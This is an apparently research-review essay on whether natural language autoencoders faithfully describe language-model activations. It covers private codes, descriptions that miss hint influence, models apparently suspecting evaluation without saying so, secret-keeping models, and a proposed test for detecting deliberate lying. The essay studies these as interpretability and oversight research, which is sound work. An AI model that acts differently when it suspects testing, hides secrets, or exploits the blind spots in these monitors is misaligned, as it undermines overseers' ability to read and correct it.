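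One of their examples suggests how a false claim can help. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they show that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of them resemble "Grizzell". That may be enough to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

Lek and colleagues checked claims against the text, so the high rates could include correct claims. For example, a correct report of a donor's secret would count as unsupported because the secret isn't in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the more relevant standard, that each claim should be true of the activation and grounded in it, but this is much harder to check.

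Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the activation. A false sentence can do that as well as a true one. Denamganaï proves a version of this claim. Suppose a verbalizer describes film reviews correctly, and someone swaps the words "romance" and "horror" in everything it writes. The reconstructor swaps them back before it starts work. If σ is the swap, then

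R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

so every reconstruction is exactly as accurate as before, although the descriptions now misstate the genre. The same holds for any reversible recoding, and no reconstruction score can rule one out.

Real autoencoders can come close to this. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder normally and started another on implausible descriptions. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but judges found 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

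### Looking for a private code

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, as the selector and predictor in L2X did when a pixel's position revealed the digit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French. Each change reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording.

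Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor with one from a different model family, which could not have learned any private code. Each reconstructor had to use a description to pick out a true statement about a conversation from altered versions. For the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, the replacement did as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did 12 percentage points better, which suggests some private conventions. With paraphrased statements, however, the original did 18 points worse than the replacement, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal.

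More importantly, the descriptions seldom helped anyone with this task. Denamganaï had a language model write a short true statement about each conversation, then create up to eight altered versions by changing one or two of its claims. A judge ranked the statements using either a description or the conversation itself. The score is the share of altered versions ranked below the true statement, and the floor is the judge's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. The table shows the results for 96 conversations with Qwen.

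| Evidence | Score against statements about other conversations | Score against altered statements | Floor for altered statements | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Description of one activation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |

The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but rarely showed which details were true. Gemma's share of the possible gain was higher, at 26%. The verbalizer may be only part of the problem, because a linear probe on the same activations recovered just 17% for Qwen. A single activation from the end of a conversation may hold few details in an accessible form.

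In another experiment, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer. Transcripts in which Qwen switched to the hinted answer look like those in which it would have given that answer anyway, so Denamganaï checked by asking each question again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the difference in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who relied on them achieved at most 8% of the possible gain. A model that describes activations can thus miss a concept that is present in them, as Bersia and Gaintseva also found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

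### The developers' reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their loss doesn't require truthful descriptions and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and treating the result as a hypothesis to check by other means.

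Their best example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The descriptions had therefore pointed to a fact about the donor's training that the prompt did not reveal.

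Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and turned both versions back into activation vectors. They used the difference between the two vectors to steer the model, which changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In a similar test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often. They see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation, in which the steering direction acts like a new instruction. Under that interpretation, the model's response shows that the altered activation affects the choice, but not that the original activation was a belief.

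The same disagreement arises over whether models know when researchers are testing them. On seven of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, although it never wrote this in its answers. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that tracked only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern.

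### Same text, different donors

Privileged access would be much easier to establish if the text were the same every time and only the donor changed. Li and colleagues propose something similar, using inputs to which the donor and the reader would give different answers. With several donors, the experiment would have five steps:

1. Make *k* copies of a model and teach each one a different answer to the same questions, assigned at random. One copy learns that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza, and another that it is ramen.
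2. Ask each copy directly, and keep the questions to which every copy gives the answer it learned.
3. Run all the copies on the same text, which names Maria but no food.
4. Give each copy's activations, with the same question, to a reader that has learned none of the answers.
5. Count how often the reader gives the answer of the donor whose activations it received.

A reader that relies only on the text and its own knowledge has no basis for answering differently for different donors. Any one answer is correct for at most one donor, so the reader's expected accuracy with *k* donors can't exceed 1/*k*, or 25% with four. A reliably higher score would require privileged information. If the reader fails, a linear probe on the same activations could help show whether they contained the answer.

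The secret-word test comes close to this design. Always naming the same word would be correct for one of the 20 models, or 5%, while Karvonen and colleagues' oracle reached 21%. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They ran a secret-keeping model and its original on the same text, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and gave the difference to the original model's verbalizer. The descriptions contained the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text was identical for every secret, and the verbalizer had never learned the secrets. This is good evidence that a reader can put privileged information into words.

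A secret word is probably an easy case, because the model has trained extensively on that one word and carries a trace of it even in unrelated text. An intention to deceive may be present only briefly. To test for it, researchers could compare two donors that give the same false answer to the same question, one because it learned the falsehood as a fact and the other because it learned to hide the truth. The transcripts would be identical, so a reader could not tell from them which donor was lying. The donors' training would otherwise need to be similar, or the reader might detect some other difference between them.
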